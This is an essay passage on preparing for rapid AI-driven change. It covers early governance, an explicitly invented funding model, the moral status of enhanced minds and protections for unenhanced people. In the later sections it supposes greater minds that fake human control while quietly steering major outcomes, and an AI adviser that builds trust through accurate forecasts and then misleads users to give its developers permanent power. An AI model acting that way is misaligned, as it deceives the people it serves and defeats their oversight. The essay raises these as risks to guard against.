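In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think some decisions can't wait. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions keep making decisions at about their present speed. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

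MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for some problems besides alignment before superintelligence arrives. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over, making all other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can be left until then, but argue that some will arrive earlier, such as new weapons that weaker AI helps to design. Some solutions also become unavailable if people wait. Rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but a country with a decisive lead has little reason to sign.

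Some institutions also take too long to reform once the change has begun. A US rule requires the drug regulator to give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, which may partly explain why its meeting on the first COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends steps that people could take today. Governments could spread data centres and chip production among democratic countries, remove obstacles to using AI in their own work, and start designing laws on the rights of digital minds and on property in space. Researchers could build and test AI tools for forecasting and negotiation. None of these steps requires predicting what a greater mind will think. Before the first enhanced child or emulation exists,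 legislators could likewise decide who may have strong enhancement and whether anyone may copy an emulation.

But decisions made early may be bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments. Moral views changed as well. In 1927, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization by eight votes to one. An American who tried in 1925 to write a law on human heredity that would last a hundred years might well have included compulsory sterilization.

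Planners could reduce this danger by settling procedures and limits on power, and leaving other questions to later generations. They could also make laws expire unless legislators renew them, but the right interval would depend on the pace of change. If a century's worth of new technology arrived in ten years, a law with a ten-year term would have to cover all of it before legislators had to reconsider the law.

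### Dividing a fixed budget

A funder has to choose among these strategies without knowing which assumptions are right. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34.33 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI. The fund planned to give out $20–40 million in 2026, about a tenth of it through the enhancement round.

Consider a funder with $30 million to divide among enhancement, alignment research and slowing AI. The following numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see which assumptions matter:

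- Enhanced researchers need 45 years to produce a solution to alignment. The first strongly enhanced people might turn 25 in about 2062, and they would then need time to do the work.
- If they get those 45 years, they have a 50% chance of success. Spending $10 million on enhancement raises this by one percentage point.
- Spending $10 million on alignment research by unenhanced people raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.1 points, whenever AGI arrives.
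- Spending $10 million on slowing AI raises the chance of a 45-year halt by half a point.
- Each further $10 million in the same field achieves half as much as the previous $10 million.

Let *h* be the chance of a long halt and *p* the yearly chance of AGI without one. Then:

chance that the researchers get 45 years = *h* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*)⁴⁵

A funder who expects AGI soon might set *p* at 10%, while one who expects it later might set *p* at 3%. The table shows how many percentage points the first $10 million in each field would add to the chance of a safe outcome, and how each funder should divide the whole budget.

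| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of a long halt | Chance of 45 years | Enhancement | Alignment research | Slowing AI | Best division of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 | $20m slowing AI, $10m alignment |
| 10% | 20% | 21% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 | $20m slowing AI, $10m enhancement |
| 3% | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.19 | $20m enhancement, $10m slowing AI |
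| 3% | 20% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 | $20m enhancement, $10m slowing AI |

If AGI is likely soon and nobody will stop it, enhancement is almost worthless. A one in five chance of a long halt makes enhancement about twenty times as valuable, even though the forecast for AGI without a halt is the same. The value of enhancement therefore depends on whether the researchers will get 45 years, which either slow progress in AI or a halt could give them. In this example, the first $10 million does more good in enhancement than in alignment research if the chance of getting 45 years is above 10%. A funder could reach that figure by believing AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, or by expecting AGI soon but giving a long halt a chance of about 9%.

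The choice between slowing AI and alignment research depends on how much each can achieve with the money. If alignment research were three times as productive as assumed here, the funder in the top row should spend $20 million on it and $10 million on slowing AI. The figures also assume that enhancement helps only with safety. If enhanced people would speed up AGI development enough to cancel that benefit, the funder should spend nothing on enhancement at any timeline. Greaves's problem applies here too, because a funder can put a number on that effect without good evidence even for whether it is positive or negative.

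### Whether greater minds would have higher moral status

All four strategies could succeed and still leave the world to minds far more capable than the planners. In the best future Vinge imagined, humans become their own successors and remember where they came from. He hoped that people who stayed as they were would receive "benign treatment", and perhaps even appear to be masters of godlike slaves.

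Unenhanced people could appear to control greater minds without actually doing so. They could test their power by insisting on something the greater minds advised against and seeing whether it happened. But greater minds that wanted to keep up the illusion could give way on minor questions and quietly control the outcome of major ones.

Superhuman minds might treat unenhanced people differently depending on whether they considered them equals in moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests matter for their own sake. Most people think a mouse has some moral status but less than a person, which is why scientists are allowed to do experiments on mice that would be forbidden on people. If a posthuman stood as far above a person as a person stands above a mouse, it might claim the same permission to experiment on people.

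In 2009, Allen Buchanan argued against this. On his view, everyone who can understand and act on moral reasons is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. We already apply this rule to each other. Someone with an IQ of 160 has no greater right to life than someone with an IQ of 90, and someone with an IQ of 260 shouldn't have one either.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that we can't rule out a moral status higher than that of persons. A stone has none, a mouse has some and a person has more, so there may be a further step for what he called post-persons. A mouse can't understand why persons have a higher status than it does, and we might be just as unable to understand why post-persons would have a higher status than ours. He concluded that creating them would be wrong, because existing people might be sacrificed for their benefit, while nobody would be wronged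 if post-persons never existed.

Agar's series of steps is short, and humans may already be on the highest one. Humans differ from mice in being able to discuss what they and others owe each other, and posthumans would share that ability with them. Buchanan has the better argument, but planners can't rely on greater minds to agree with him. Even without superhuman reasoning, humans have often convinced themselves that people they wanted to exploit counted for less.

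Buchanan also identified the danger that an enhanced majority might judge unenhanced adults incompetent, even if nobody had a higher status. Societies deny children the vote because they consider them incompetent, not because children matter less than adults. If enhancement raised the average IQ by 30 points and voters had to meet the new average, only about one in 44 people alive today would qualify.

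### Protecting people who stay as they are

The most obvious protection would be to give unenhanced people constitutional rights to their homes, their livelihoods and their freedom to refuse enhancement. These rights would be most useful if ordinary people could tell when someone had violated them. For example, a rule that nobody may take a person's home without consent is much easier to monitor than a promise to give proper weight to that person's interests. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly suggests that a superhuman AI might govern through a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, which would make the future easier to understand than a modern legal system.

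But somebody has to enforce the law. In a treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would take no more of their land unless three quarters of their adult men agreed. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the promise. The Kiowa and Comanche understood the treaty, but the United States controlled the courts and the army.

Representation could give unenhanced people some control over the laws. Equal votes might not be enough, because a company that ran 60 million copies of an emulation could outvote a country's 50 million unenhanced voters. A constitution could instead give unenhanced people their own chamber with the power to veto laws. A veto suits people who don't fully understand a proposal, for the reason Yudkowsky gave for trusting warnings more than instructions, but they could also use it to block laws that would help them.

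The chamber would struggle to keep up if greater minds produced new laws much faster than its members could read them. Vinge quotes a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. If that happened, the chamber's power might also fade. Taxpayers and soldiers can make demands because governments depend on them, but they would lose that power once machines did their work.

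Members of the chamber would therefore need trusted intermediaries, such as mildly enhanced people or AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people can later check, and that people might then trust it on harder questions. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. But an adviser with an excellent record of forecasting harvests and elections could still mislead its users about a single decision that would give its developers permanent power.

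Consulting several advisers would help only if they made different mistakes. If three advisers each had an independent 10% chance of giving bad advice, all three would do so only once in a thousand decisions. But if they shared a flaw because the same company had trained them, they could all give bad advice one time in ten. People might also become so wary of skilful persuasion that they rejected good advice along with bad, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a serious risk.

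Tallinn's priorities include a protection in case all of these fail. Shapira describes work on "protective moralities", which might lead even an uncontrollable AI to treat humans well, and calls it a last-ditch effort that is better than nothing. Nobody could know in advance whether it would work.

Enhanced humans would have a more familiar reason to be kind to unenhanced people. Most of the first generation would probably want laws that protected their unenhanced parents. Their great-grandchildren might not know anyone unenhanced, and could repeal those laws.
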